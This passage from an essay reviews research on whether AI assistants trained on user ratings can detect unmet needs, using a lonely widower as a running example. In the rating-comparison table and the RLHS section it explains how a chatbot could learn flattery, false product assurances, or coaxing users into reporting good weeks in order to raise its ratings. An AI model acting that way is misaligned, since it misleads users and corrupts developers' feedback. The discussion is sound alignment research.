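| A review of a medicine that spoils their appetite | No | Weeks after a doctor changes it |

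Ratings should be a fairly good guide in the first row and a poor one in the last two. The timing of the rating also matters. People in Naveed and Fain's study rated the model before anyone had replied to their emails, so they could see how the emails read but not whether the shop replaced the headphones.

Even someone who knows about a problem and watches it improve may credit the wrong cause. Most people in the breakup trial felt better after a week whether or not they had used the chatbot. Tom can easily tell why an omelette turned out well, but if his appetite came back in the spring, he might credit the recipes when it had returned because he ran out of tablets.

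Anderson and colleagues want developers to offer at least one mode trained for people's long-term well-being, which users could choose and overrule. Developers would measure results such as regret and progress towards goals some time after the conversation. They also suggest letting people choose whether the assistant carries out a request, thinks it through with them or challenges them. Tom could then ask to be challenged about his health but not about his company at dinner, though he would still have to suspect something was wrong before he thought of asking.

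### Why well-being scores are not measures of need

The well-being scales in these trials don't measure needs directly. Most are questionnaires about how people feel, so like ratings they are self-reports, though about a person's life rather than a chatbot's reply. Someone who has got used to eating alone might give the same cheerful answers as someone who enjoys it.

Colton's test for a need compares a person's life with and without the thing. A randomised trial makes that comparison well for groups, but the average result may not be true of Tom. A higher average score also doesn't show that anyone started below the threshold. Some of the students who enjoyed using Flourish may already have been doing well, in which case the app gave them something pleasant that they didn't need.

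Luettgau and colleagues did use short depression and anxiety questionnaires, each with a cut-off. Between 6% and 8% of people in each group got markedly worse or crossed into the range that suggests a clinical problem, whatever they had talked about. But a person's life can start to go badly in other ways without their reaching the cut-off for depression. Tom, for example, could lose a stone in weight and stay on the healthy side of both cut-offs.

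A well-being score also doesn't show what is missing from someone's life. If Tom's score fell by five points, the cause could be his tablets, his grief, a quarrel with his sister or a bad week with his knees. If it rose by as much after he talked to an assistant, he might still be taking the same tablets. To find out whether the assistant had helped meet his need for a review, someone would have to ask whether he had been to the pharmacist and what happened to his appetite afterwards.

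## How well people know one another's needs

Even a sister, a nurse or an old friend can be wrong about what a person needs. A fair test of a machine therefore compares it with attentive people as accurate as they really are, not with an observer who never makes mistakes. Most of the evidence on that accuracy concerns preferences, which are easier to check than needs because researchers can compare a guess about what someone wants with the person's own answer.

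### Relatives who guess what a patient would choose

When a patient is too ill to decide, doctors often ask a relative to choose what the patient would have chosen. The patient can't then confirm whether the relative chose correctly, so most researchers use imaginary cases, as *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains. For example, they might ask a patient who is still mentally capable whether they would want a ventilator if a stroke left them in a coma, and separately ask the relative to predict the answer.

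*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) combined 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates (the people who would decide for them). The surrogates correctly predicted the patients' treatment preferences 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role, or if the two had discussed the patient's wishes.

Later work on dementia gives similar figures. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) found a median agreement of 71% between surrogates and patients, with a range from 33% to 100%. Both extremes come from one trial of 14 pairs, in which all the surrogates who had watched a video of someone with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who had only heard a description. In some studies, surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand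 were clearly more accurate, but an analysis of 2,750 couples found no improvement.

Surrogates also tend to think they know more than they do. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, asked 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over what their partners would want in the last six months of life. Participants judged how important each of 11 topics was to their partner on a four-point scale. On average, they matched their partner's exact answer on 5.1 topics and correctly judged whether the topic was important on 8.6. But 42% were wrong about whether their partner cared about choosing where to die, and 30% were wrong about whether their partner minded dying alone.

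More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Those who said "very well" scored higher than those who said they knew little, but by only about two-thirds of a point out of 11. Some couples may have filled in the forms together, which would make these scores too high.

*A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests that some wrong predictions about a partner arise because the two people differ in how much risk they would accept. A wrong prediction therefore doesn't always mean that someone has misread their partner.

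### Knowing the person and knowing the average

An accuracy of 68% or 71% means little until we know how well a stranger could do. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, researchers asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. The surrogates were right about 192 patients, or 96%, but 195 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who said yes for everyone would have been right more often. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who didn't want it.

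Statisticians allow for this with a measure called kappa, which compares people's agreement with what chance would produce. Here 97.5% of patients said yes, and so did 97.5% of surrogates. By chance alone they would agree 0.975² + 0.025² = 95.1% of the time. Kappa is the part of the remaining gap that they closed:

κ = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) = 0.18

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In the study's other three scenarios, kappa was lower still, even though surrogates were right 76.5% of the time overall. A relative can therefore be right about most of a patient's wishes because most people share them, and still miss the wishes particular to that patient.

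A computer can use the average too. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes three models trained on answers from 1,811 people in the same Swiss survey that Meier and colleagues used. The models predicted whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart stopped, and the best was right 70.6% of the time. All three, including a simple model that used only demographic data, were right more often than people's own partners. In Meier and colleagues' smaller sample, 63% wanted resuscitation, so guessing yes for everyone would have been right about that often. The best model probably did only a little better.

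Researchers have also begun to test language models. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, researchers gave GPT-4, now an old model, 28 treatment choices from each of 50 patients and asked it to predict 20 more. In *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, researchers gave GPT-4 up to five choices about kidney transplants from each of 605 patients and asked it to predict another. But the patients in both tests were synthetic, generated from real patients' answers. Such tests can show whether a model picks up the pattern in someone's earlier choices, but not how its predictions compare with a relative's, because synthetic patients have no relatives.

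None of this tests knowledge of needs. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out that if one treatment were clearly best for a patient, doctors could simply give it. Predictions matter when the choice depends on how the patient weighs the risks and benefits. Someone who predicts those choices poorly may still be good at noticing needs, such as when a brother isn't eating.

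Some relatives also think that predicting a patient's preferences is the wrong goal. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient. Most liked the idea of a computer that predicted the patient's wishes, but five said they wouldn't use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests rather than the patient's wishes.

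### Imagining and asking

*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) found in 25 experiments that telling people to imagine another person's point of view made them slightly less accurate overall at judging that person. In each experiment, some participants received this instruction. In the first 15, participants judged strangers from pictures or videos, for example by saying what the strangers felt or whether a smile was genuine. In most of the others, couples or new acquaintances predicted each other's tastes and opinions. People are often advised to put themselves in someone else's shoes, and about two-thirds of those surveyed for the paper expected this to improve accuracy.

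The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner. It involved 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One member of each couple predicted how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements, such as one about wanting to spend a year in London or Paris. Before predicting, some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that partner, and others spent five minutes asking their partner about the statements. Afterwards, everyone who had made predictions estimated how many answers they had predicted exactly.

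| What people did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | How many they thought they had right |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined their partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 6.4 and 7.4 | 13.5 and 14.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Random guessing on the seven-point scale would get about 2.9 of the 20 right. The difference between 4.9 and 4.0 could be chance, but people who had imagined their partner's day were also further from the right answer on average, and that is less likely to be chance. Asking helped only with the statements the couple had discussed. This may explain some of the disagreement among the dementia studies, since a general talk about values may not cover feeding tubes.

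The test favoured asking, because it counted whatever the partner said as the truth. Eyal and colleagues compare this to letting students ask their teacher for the exam answers. They were surprised that people who had asked were hardly more confident than people who hadn't. So Tom's sister may feel that she understands him equally well whether she has asked him about his evenings or only imagined them.

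### What this means for accounts of attention

These results raise a problem for Murdoch's example of the mother-in-law. M looks again at D without learning anything new about her, much as the people in the experiment thought harder about partners they already knew. Murdoch hoped that people would see others more truly as they became less self-centred, but removing one's own bias helps only if something more accurate replaces it. In four of the experiments, Eyal and colleagues gave people a puzzle that required them to set aside something they knew but a character in a story didn't. Imagining the character's point of view helped people solve the puzzle, but the same kind of effort didn't make them better at reading real faces.

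People's own views can sometimes help them predict what someone else wants. Eyal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which married people would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had assumed that their spouse agreed with them about everything.

Murdoch could fairly reply that five minutes of imagining on instruction is very different from years of patient looking, and that M was trying to correct a prejudice, not predict D's answers to a questionnaire. The comparison groups were also already thinking about the other person, so the experiments tested only whether extra effort helped. And people need some imagination to come up with a good question. Tom's sister may have to picture him alone at the table before she thinks to ask what he does with the leftovers.

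Accounts that rely on listening do better. Weil's "What are you going through?" is a request for new information, and Noddings also tells carers to ask. But Eyal and colleagues acknowledge that people may not tell the truth or know their own minds. If Tom's sister asked whether he needed someone to look at his tablets, he would say no. She could predict that answer correctly and still not know about the need, unless she also looked for what McLeod calls signs.

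### When staff and patients rate the same needs

Mental health care provides a more direct test, because staff there have to judge what people need as well as what they want. Many services use the Camberwell Assessment of Need, which researchers in London developed in the 1990s. It covers 22 areas of life, including food, physical health, money and company. The patient and a staff member separately rate whether the patient has no need, a met need or an unmet need in each area.

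In 1998, Mike Slade and colleagues compared patients' and staff's answers about the needs of people with psychosis in south London. Patients and staff reported similar numbers of needs, but they agreed less often about unmet needs than about met ones. Unmet needs matter most here because someone still has to address them.

In further studies up to 2005, Slade and colleagues found that, of the two sets of answers, the patients' own was more closely related to their quality of life. They concluded that services should give particular weight to the unmet needs that patients report. These findings are good evidence against assuming that a trained observer knows best, and they support asking people about their needs directly.

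This doesn't show that patients were right whenever they and staff disagreed. Patients also rated their own quality of life, so a bad mood could have affected both sets of answers. A patient who felt hopeless one week might report more unmet needs and a worse life, even though neither had changed. And if staff noticed a need that a patient had missed, their assessment would look less accurate if the patient still felt content and rated their life highly.

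On this form, Tom might well report no need under "physical health" or "company", and his sister or a nurse might disagree about both. The disagreement would give them a reason to talk about his dinners, though it wouldn't show who was right.

### Therapists' forecasts and a statistical rule

Therapists spend hours listening to one person, so they should be well placed to notice when that person is getting worse. In *A Lab Test and Algorithms for Identifying Clients at Risk for Treatment Failure* (2005), Hannan and colleagues compared therapists' forecasts with a rule based on clients' own ratings. The clients regularly answered 45 questions about their symptoms, their relationships and how they were coping with work or study. The rule worked roughly like this:

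1. Using records of earlier clients, the researchers worked out how people's scores usually changed, depending on how distressed they were at the start.
2. A computer compared each new client's latest score with the usual score for someone who had started at the same level.
3. If the client was doing much worse than that, the rule predicted that they would finish therapy worse than they began.

Of 550 clients, 40 got worse. The therapists knew roughly how often clients deteriorate, but they predicted it for only three clients and were right about one. The rule identified 36 of the 40 who got worse.

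As with the stroke drug, overall accuracy makes the problem hard to see. The therapists' predictions were correct for 509 of the 550 clients, or 93%, but someone who predicted that nobody would get worse would have been correct for 510.

The comparison wasn't entirely fair to therapists. The same questionnaire supplied the rule's data and determined who had got worse, so therapists got no credit for noticing anything it didn't cover. A rule that catches most people in trouble will also raise some false alarms. Therapists may also be reluctant to predict that their own work will fail, because it helps to be hopeful with a client. But a carer who is fond of someone has similar reasons to be hopeful, so the result should concern Tom's sister too.

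### Rating a life and rating an answer

The rule did so well partly because clients only had to report how they were, without knowing what they needed. Tom could do the same without suspecting his tablets. Every Sunday he could record his weight, how much of his dinner he usually finished and how often he had eaten with someone else. If he went from finishing most of his dinner to finishing half, a simple rule could flag the change before his sister noticed, because she sees him only every other Thursday, when he probably makes an effort.

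Tom's weekly record and his thumbs up are both ratings, but they work differently.

| | Rating his condition | Rating an answer |
|---|---|---|
| What he is asked | How much of your dinner did you finish this week? | Was this reply good? |
| What his answer is compared with | His earlier answers and how other people usually progress | His or other people's ratings of other replies |
| What a falling score suggests | He may be getting worse | He likes the replies less |
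| What could raise the score without helping him | Persuading him to report bigger dinners | Flattery, or avoiding awkward questions |

The last row matters if developers train an assistant on people's ratings of their condition. Hannan and colleagues used the scores only to predict who was in trouble. An assistant rewarded whenever Tom reported a good week might learn to make him report good weeks even when they weren't good, so someone would need to check his answers against his weight.

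A questionnaire also covers only what its designers thought to include. A falling score, like the well-being scores in the chatbot trials, doesn't show the cause. To find the cause, Tom's sister would still have to ask him when food had stopped tasting right, look in the fridge and read the leaflet that came with his tablets.

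## What interviews, memory, hindsight and stated reasons add

Tom's sister can ask him questions, remember his answers and check on him a month later. A thumbs up on a recipe gives an assistant none of the evidence she can gather this way. Researchers have tried to supply similar evidence by letting people describe what they want, interviewing them, storing their earlier conversations, or delaying ratings until people know how the advice turned out.

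### Past choices or written instructions

Someone who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington may get one with a very long layover, because they never thought to rule it out. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives this example and tests whether an agent does better with a record of a person's choices than with the person's instructions.

In one study, 267 American adults chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them. One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 saw a person's 13 choices, and another copy read the instructions. Both then predicted what the person would choose from 13 new pairs. People could win real money from the agents' decisions, so they had a reason to write good instructions.

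The copy that saw the choices predicted 74% of the new ones correctly (about 9.6 out of 13), the copy that read the instructions predicted 71% (about 9.2), and a copy that knew nothing about the person predicted 65% (about 8.5). The agent learned as much from two of a person's harder choices as it did from the instructions.

The main problem was how people wrote. When Claude wrote a description of each person based on their 13 choices, an agent that read it did about as well as one that saw the choices. Claude's descriptions were more than six times as long as people's own. Written instructions still worked better for 28% of people, but people were bad at telling which method suited them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate agent, which isn't reliably better than chance.

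The test favoured choices because the right answer was another choice of the same kind. The lotteries also stated their odds, so nobody lacked a crucial fact, whereas Tom does. An agent that had seen 13 of his suppers would predict the next one very well, and a note asking for "something quick" might do slightly worse. But Tom could mention in a note that everything tastes of metal, which no list of suppers would reveal. Past choices can therefore be a better guide than notes to his goal needs, such as eggs, but a worse guide to what is wrong.

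When the two kinds of evidence conflicted in this experiment, Claude agents given both followed the written instructions 67% of the time, compared with 49% for agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.4. If Tom wrote that he wanted to cook properly again but kept choosing omelettes, the assistant's response might depend on which company's model it used.

### Interviews and questions

People reveal more in a long interview than in a short note. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. The models matched people's answers to a large social survey 85% as well as people matched their own answers when they retook it two weeks later. For example, if someone repeated 80% of their answers, their model would match about 68% of the originals.

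Later tests of such "digital twins" were less encouraging. In 2025, Olivier Toubia and colleagues reported an average correlation of only about 0.2 between people's answers and those of twins built from their earlier survey answers. A twin can get many answers right by matching what most people think, just as relatives could predict who would want the stroke drug. The correlation is a stricter test because it measures how well twins track the differences between people.

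Even a perfect twin would only predict what Tom would say, so if someone asked it whether he needed company at dinner, it would answer no.

An interviewer who asks about the problem itself may learn more. Google researchers tried this with people who wanted to prepare for a medical appointment. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, analysed 866 conversations between 802 American adults and a chatbot in the Google Health app. They had randomly assigned some people to a chatbot with minimal instructions and the rest to one that followed a set procedure:

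1. It asked about the visit, the person's symptoms and any relevant medical history.
2. It explained what was likely to happen at the appointment.
3. It answered general health questions.
4. It suggested questions and topics to raise.
5. It kept a summary up to date throughout.

The two chatbots used the same language model and differed only in their instructions. Three clinicians, who didn't know how the study worked, reviewed 272 completed conversations. They judged every step comprehensive in 67.2% of conversations with the structured chatbot and 50.6% of conversations with the other. The structured chatbot's suggestions and summaries also fitted patients' circumstances more often. The two chatbots did about equally well on safety. Among patients who answered a survey, 73.8% of those who used the structured chatbot felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those who used the other.

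This is encouraging for Tom, because it suggests that a model may already be able to ask useful questions and only needs instructions to do so. If he had a routine check-up next week, a chatbot that asked about his medicines and recent changes might put "food tastes odd since the new tablets" at the top of his list. That would help identify the need, and the appointment would give him a chance to have it met. But everyone in the study already wanted to prepare for a visit. Tom hasn't booked one, because he thinks he eats small dinners because of his age.

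The study also has little evidence about what happened after people used the chatbots. Only 59 people reported seeing a clinician within two weeks. The topics they had prepared were raised by 33 of the 46 who had used the structured chatbot (72%) and 9 of the 13 who had used the other one (69%). These groups are too small to reveal anything but a very large difference.

Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between patients' ratings and clinicians' ratings of the same conversations. They conclude that patient satisfaction does not guarantee clinical quality, which is probably right but goes further than their test supports. They looked for correlations stronger than 0.3, so they could have missed weaker ones. Clinicians also rated most steps highly, which left little variation for patients' ratings to correlate with.

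### Memory of earlier conversations

Tom rarely says anything alarming in a single conversation. In January he might mention a new tablet, in February ask how to make soup taste of something, and in March want recipes that use one egg instead of two. An assistant could connect these conversations only if it had stored them.

Tom's three requests are the best case for memory, but the main recent trial didn't test memory on anything like them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot with summaries of that person's earlier conversations, one with a profile based on a long questionnaire, or one with no personal information.

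People rated the version with memory as more personalised than the plain one by 0.67 standard deviations, and the version with the profile by 0.79. Those are fairly large effects, but people didn't find either personalised version more useful, competent or appropriate than the plain one. Ratings of usefulness rose over the five days at much the same rate for all three versions.

After the first session, people with a personalised version were less inclined to follow its advice. Memories can't have been the reason, because the version with memory had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions to personalise may explain it, since a chatbot that seems to know someone too soon can feel presumptuous. Similarly, if a stranger at the bus stop told Tom he looked lonely, Tom would probably resent it, even if the stranger was right.

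The trial can't show whether memory helps a system find needs, because the researchers told the chatbots to use what people had said but not to speculate beyond it. An assistant that obeyed this rule wouldn't connect the tablets with the soup. The trial also mainly measured people's impressions rather than how they were doing weeks later, unlike the UK AI Security Institute's trial.

Part of what philosophers mean by attention also requires memory. If Tom explains that he can't follow a conversation in a noisy room, an attentive friend won't suggest the lunch club again next week. A system without memory can accept the correction but loses it when the conversation ends.

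### Ratings collected after the consequences

People usually rate advice before they know whether it worked. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing the rater a simulated outcome first. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, and the method works like this:

1. A chatbot advises a user, who may be real or simulated.
2. The user makes a decision, such as which television to buy.
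3. A second language model, the simulator, predicts how the decision turns out.
4. A judge compares two such episodes, with their outcomes, and picks the better one.
5. A standard algorithm trains the chatbot on the judge's choices.

An immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen, and the chatbot can influence that. Write b(s) for the probability the user gives to outcome s after the conversation, P(s) for the simulator's probability, and U(s) for how good the outcome would be. Then

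value in foresight = sum of b(s) × U(s)

value in hindsight = sum of P(s) × U(s)

The chatbot can raise the value in foresight by making false promises, but these can't raise the value in hindsight as long as the developers keep the chatbot's conversation with the user out of the simulator's instructions.

Suppose Tom wants a slow cooker that switches itself off, and there is only a 20% chance that the one on offer does. A suitable cooker is worth 1 to him, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot assures him that it switches off, he might put the chance at 90% and buy it. He would then expect a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so training on immediate ratings would favour the false assurance over an honest reply that led him to buy nothing. In hindsight the cooker is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so training on hindsight ratings would favour the honest reply.

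The simulator doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. If it estimated the chance at 40%, the cooker would be worth −0.2, and the chatbot would still do better by being honest. But if it estimated the chance at 60%, the cooker would be worth 0.2, and the chatbot would learn to recommend it. Hindsight simulation therefore removes the reward for misleading people, but the simulator can still make mistakes.

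Liang and colleagues used language models as users, simulators and judges during training, then tested two of the resulting shopping chatbots on 200 people. Each person had a requirement, such as a particular screen resolution, and rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met it.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
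| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that gave people much better results. This is the clearest success among the methods here, but the task was easy to simulate because the researchers told people what they needed and could check a list of product features to see whether they had got it.

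People who bought nothing got no new information before giving their second rating. This matters for Tom because the assistant's worst replies to him leave something out. If it gives him a recipe without mentioning his tablets, the recipe turns out fine and he has nothing to regret.

A simulator could help if it covered a longer period of his life. It might show the judge that the man would lose a stone by spring if the assistant gave him only recipes, but not if it asked about new medicines. For that, the developers would have to simulate his weight as well as his supper. They would also have to include the tablets, or at least allow for the chance that a man of 71 is taking some.

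Another approach is to wait for real consequences. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE that asks people to rate some of their chatbot conversations. It asks them to rate a conversation again when they open an email that is on the same topic and shares enough words with it, such as a hotel booking after a chat about a holiday. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average.

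They changed their rating of how much they trusted the reply 40 times, lowering it 32 times. One person had told colleagues about a workplace policy based on what ChatGPT said, then learned that the employer had repealed it. Another described following a chatbot's recipe, needing help from YouTube and ending up with less food than expected, but that conversation was not rated through BITE.

The study had only eight participants, and trust was the only one of five qualities to show a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), so it is more a test of the software than a finding about people in general. Most of the conversations were about homework. The study does show that developers can collect second ratings during ordinary life, but BITE depends on an email to prompt them, and Tom would get no such email after leaving half his dinner.

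### What people pay attention to

Ratings collected later still don't include reasons. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) try to record reasons by asking people what they pay attention to when they make a choice that matters to them. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a good talk. By their definition, only the check for quiet reflects a value, because quiet is part of what the person cares about rather than just a practical condition.

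A chatbot powered by GPT-4 interviewed a representative sample of 500 Americans about how an AI should answer one of three difficult questions. In one, a parent asked how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. If people replied with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asked what good the rule was meant to protect, when they had lived by it, or whom they admired for doing so. It then wrote a "values card", a short list of what the person attends to, and let them correct it. About 97% of participants ended up with a card.

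GPT-4 also wrote stories about people who moved from one card's values to another's, and participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser. When most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first card to the second. They ranked the cards with PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages, in which an arrow counts for more if it comes from a highly ranked card.

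This could help with needs that only a few people have. On a question about abortion, a card from a woman who had considered having one rose towards the top under PageRank, but slipped slightly when the researchers simply counted votes. This is only one card on one question, and GPT-4's stories may have swayed the judgments. Still, it suggests that people can recognise good advice from someone with relevant experience even when they lack that experience.

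The method records what a person looks for, so it comes closer than a thumbs up to what Murdoch meant by attention. If a chatbot interviewed Tom's sister about looking after someone who lives alone, her card might list "things he used to mention and has stopped mentioning". That card would give an assistant a reason to notice when Tom stopped asking about Sunday lunches.

However, leaving out merely practical considerations would discard some of the most useful ones. A pharmacist checks when a patient started each drug only because the date may explain a symptom, so that habit wouldn't count as a value. The cards could lead an assistant to look out for Tom's health, but the assistant would need medical knowledge to know what to check. The cards also record what matters in a type of situation, not what is happening to Tom. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the results for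 later work, so although 89% of participants thought the outcome fair, the study can't show that anyone would get better help.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) include this method in a broader proposal for "thick models of value". They object that preference data leave out people's reasons, including whether a choice came from a value, an addiction or social pressure.

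They also think written principles have too little structure. Suppose a system's only instruction is to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could supply the answers, refuse, or explain the ideas without giving the answers, and each could count as helpful. They suggest four kinds of test for deciding what counts as a value:

- whether it has the right subject or form, as with the values cards
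- whether it comes from real practices or from moral situations that people have faced
- whether it serves a basic function, such as helping people live together
- whether it improves on an earlier value, for example by correcting something the earlier one overlooked

With such a model, an assistant might be able to represent "cooking for somebody" as part of what Tom thinks makes a good life, and the nightly omelette as a habit he has fallen into. It could then suggest that he invite an old friend for supper, which his ratings alone would never favour. But somebody still has to learn this about Tom, because another widower might be glad never to cook for guests again. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical. Their tests also concern what people value, not what they need, and Tom needs his medicine reviewed whether or not he values his health.

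### Standards for a good assistant

An assistant that followed a good standard for its role might serve Tom better than one that tried to work out everything about him. Pharmacists ask customers who buy a painkiller what else they are taking because that is part of doing the job well, even though most customers have nothing to report and some find the question tiresome. If an assistant had a similar duty, it would ask about appetite now and then, even though 90 users in 100 would vote against the question.

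Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe what such a standard might require of a general-purpose assistant. The assistant wouldn't assume that it knew what a person wanted, or that their wants in one setting carried over to another. When options were hard to compare, it would help the person understand them and let the person decide. It would give a person's values more weight than a passing request and leave room for those values to change, without manipulating them. It would also respect other people's interests.

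For Tom, this would mean not treating his taste for quick recipes as evidence that he wants to be left alone. The standard is harder to apply when a person's values and needs differ, as they would for a man who truly didn't care about food.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that developers already train models this way, though they don't describe it that way. When contractors compare two replies for helpfulness or harmlessness, they are mostly judging how well each meets a standard, not which one they would enjoy. This is a fair point, and it makes preference data more useful than the name suggests. But a contractor who saw only one cheerful recipe couldn't tell that the assistant had sent Tom a hundred others and never asked how he was.

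Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, would base the standard partly on basic psychological needs. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, whose theory made the term well known, identify these as autonomy, competence and relatedness (feeling connected to other people). Needs that everyone shares would make a steadier standard than wishes the assistant had helped to create.

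Kirk and colleagues identify three tensions that an assistant would have to manage: between a person's well-being now and later, between helping them and leaving them in control, and between its own company and other people's. These tensions cover Tom's need for company very well, since an assistant designed with relatedness in mind would detect that he spends every evening talking to software. They are much less useful for identifying his need for a medicine review, because that need comes from his body and prescriptions.

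The companies' guidance has moved in a similar direction. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Anthropic accepts forms of reliance that the person would endorse on reflection, and wants Claude to care whether someone who relies on it has other support. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec asking ChatGPT to support people's ties with the wider world and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional dependence.

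Either document would support asking Tom whether he has spoken to his sister. But they are statements of what the companies want, and a model may not follow them consistently. They also leave room for disagreement about how often to ask and what to do when someone who seems isolated says he is content.

### Privacy and intrusion

Most of these methods would require Tom to give up some privacy, and the ones most likely to find an unnoticed need tend to collect the most information about him.

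| Method | What a system might hold about Tom | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Interview before an appointment | His medicines, symptoms and worries | A link between the tablets and his appetite |
| Memory | Months of remarks made in passing | A slow change in how he eats |
| Ratings after real consequences | Emails, and the sites he visited in between | Whether he acted on advice and how it went |
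| Values card | What he cares about in a kind of situation | That he misses cooking for somebody |
| A standard for the role | Only his answers to routine questions | A common problem that he hasn't connected with his tablets |

People may not notice how much they disclose. In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, people shared personal information at a faster-growing rate from one session to the next when the chatbot had memory, but they didn't describe their conversations as any more intimate than the others did. They also didn't find the chatbot creepier or regret sharing more. However, the study began with a long personal questionnaire, so people who dislike such questions probably didn't volunteer.

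BITE shows one way to limit the loss of privacy. It keeps a person's browsing history on their own computer and asks them to share part of it only when a later event makes that part relevant. The person sees which period the request covers and can refuse. This is better than asking for everything on the first day, but the software still has to record the browsing and read the emails before it can ask, and one participant found the research "a bit personal". Akbulut and colleagues recommend letting people find and delete what they have shared, which would help Tom if he regretted telling the assistant about a quarrel.

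Memory can also make an assistant harder to leave. According to Kirk and colleagues, a system that builds up knowledge of one person can start to seem irreplaceable, as a friend does. If Tom had spent a year explaining himself to one company's assistant, he might keep using it mainly to avoid starting again.

Even accurate knowledge can be unwelcome. Tom may have mentioned his wife only to explain a recipe, and not want to hear about her again when he asks for a shopping list. An assistant that connected his tablets, his soup and his shrinking dinners could tell him about the connection, or it could ask whether he had started any new medicines lately. The question would feel less like surveillance, it would need no stored history, and Tom could ignore it. It might be enough to find the problem with his tablets, but it wouldn't reveal a change that he had never mentioned and that only someone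 who had known him for years could see.
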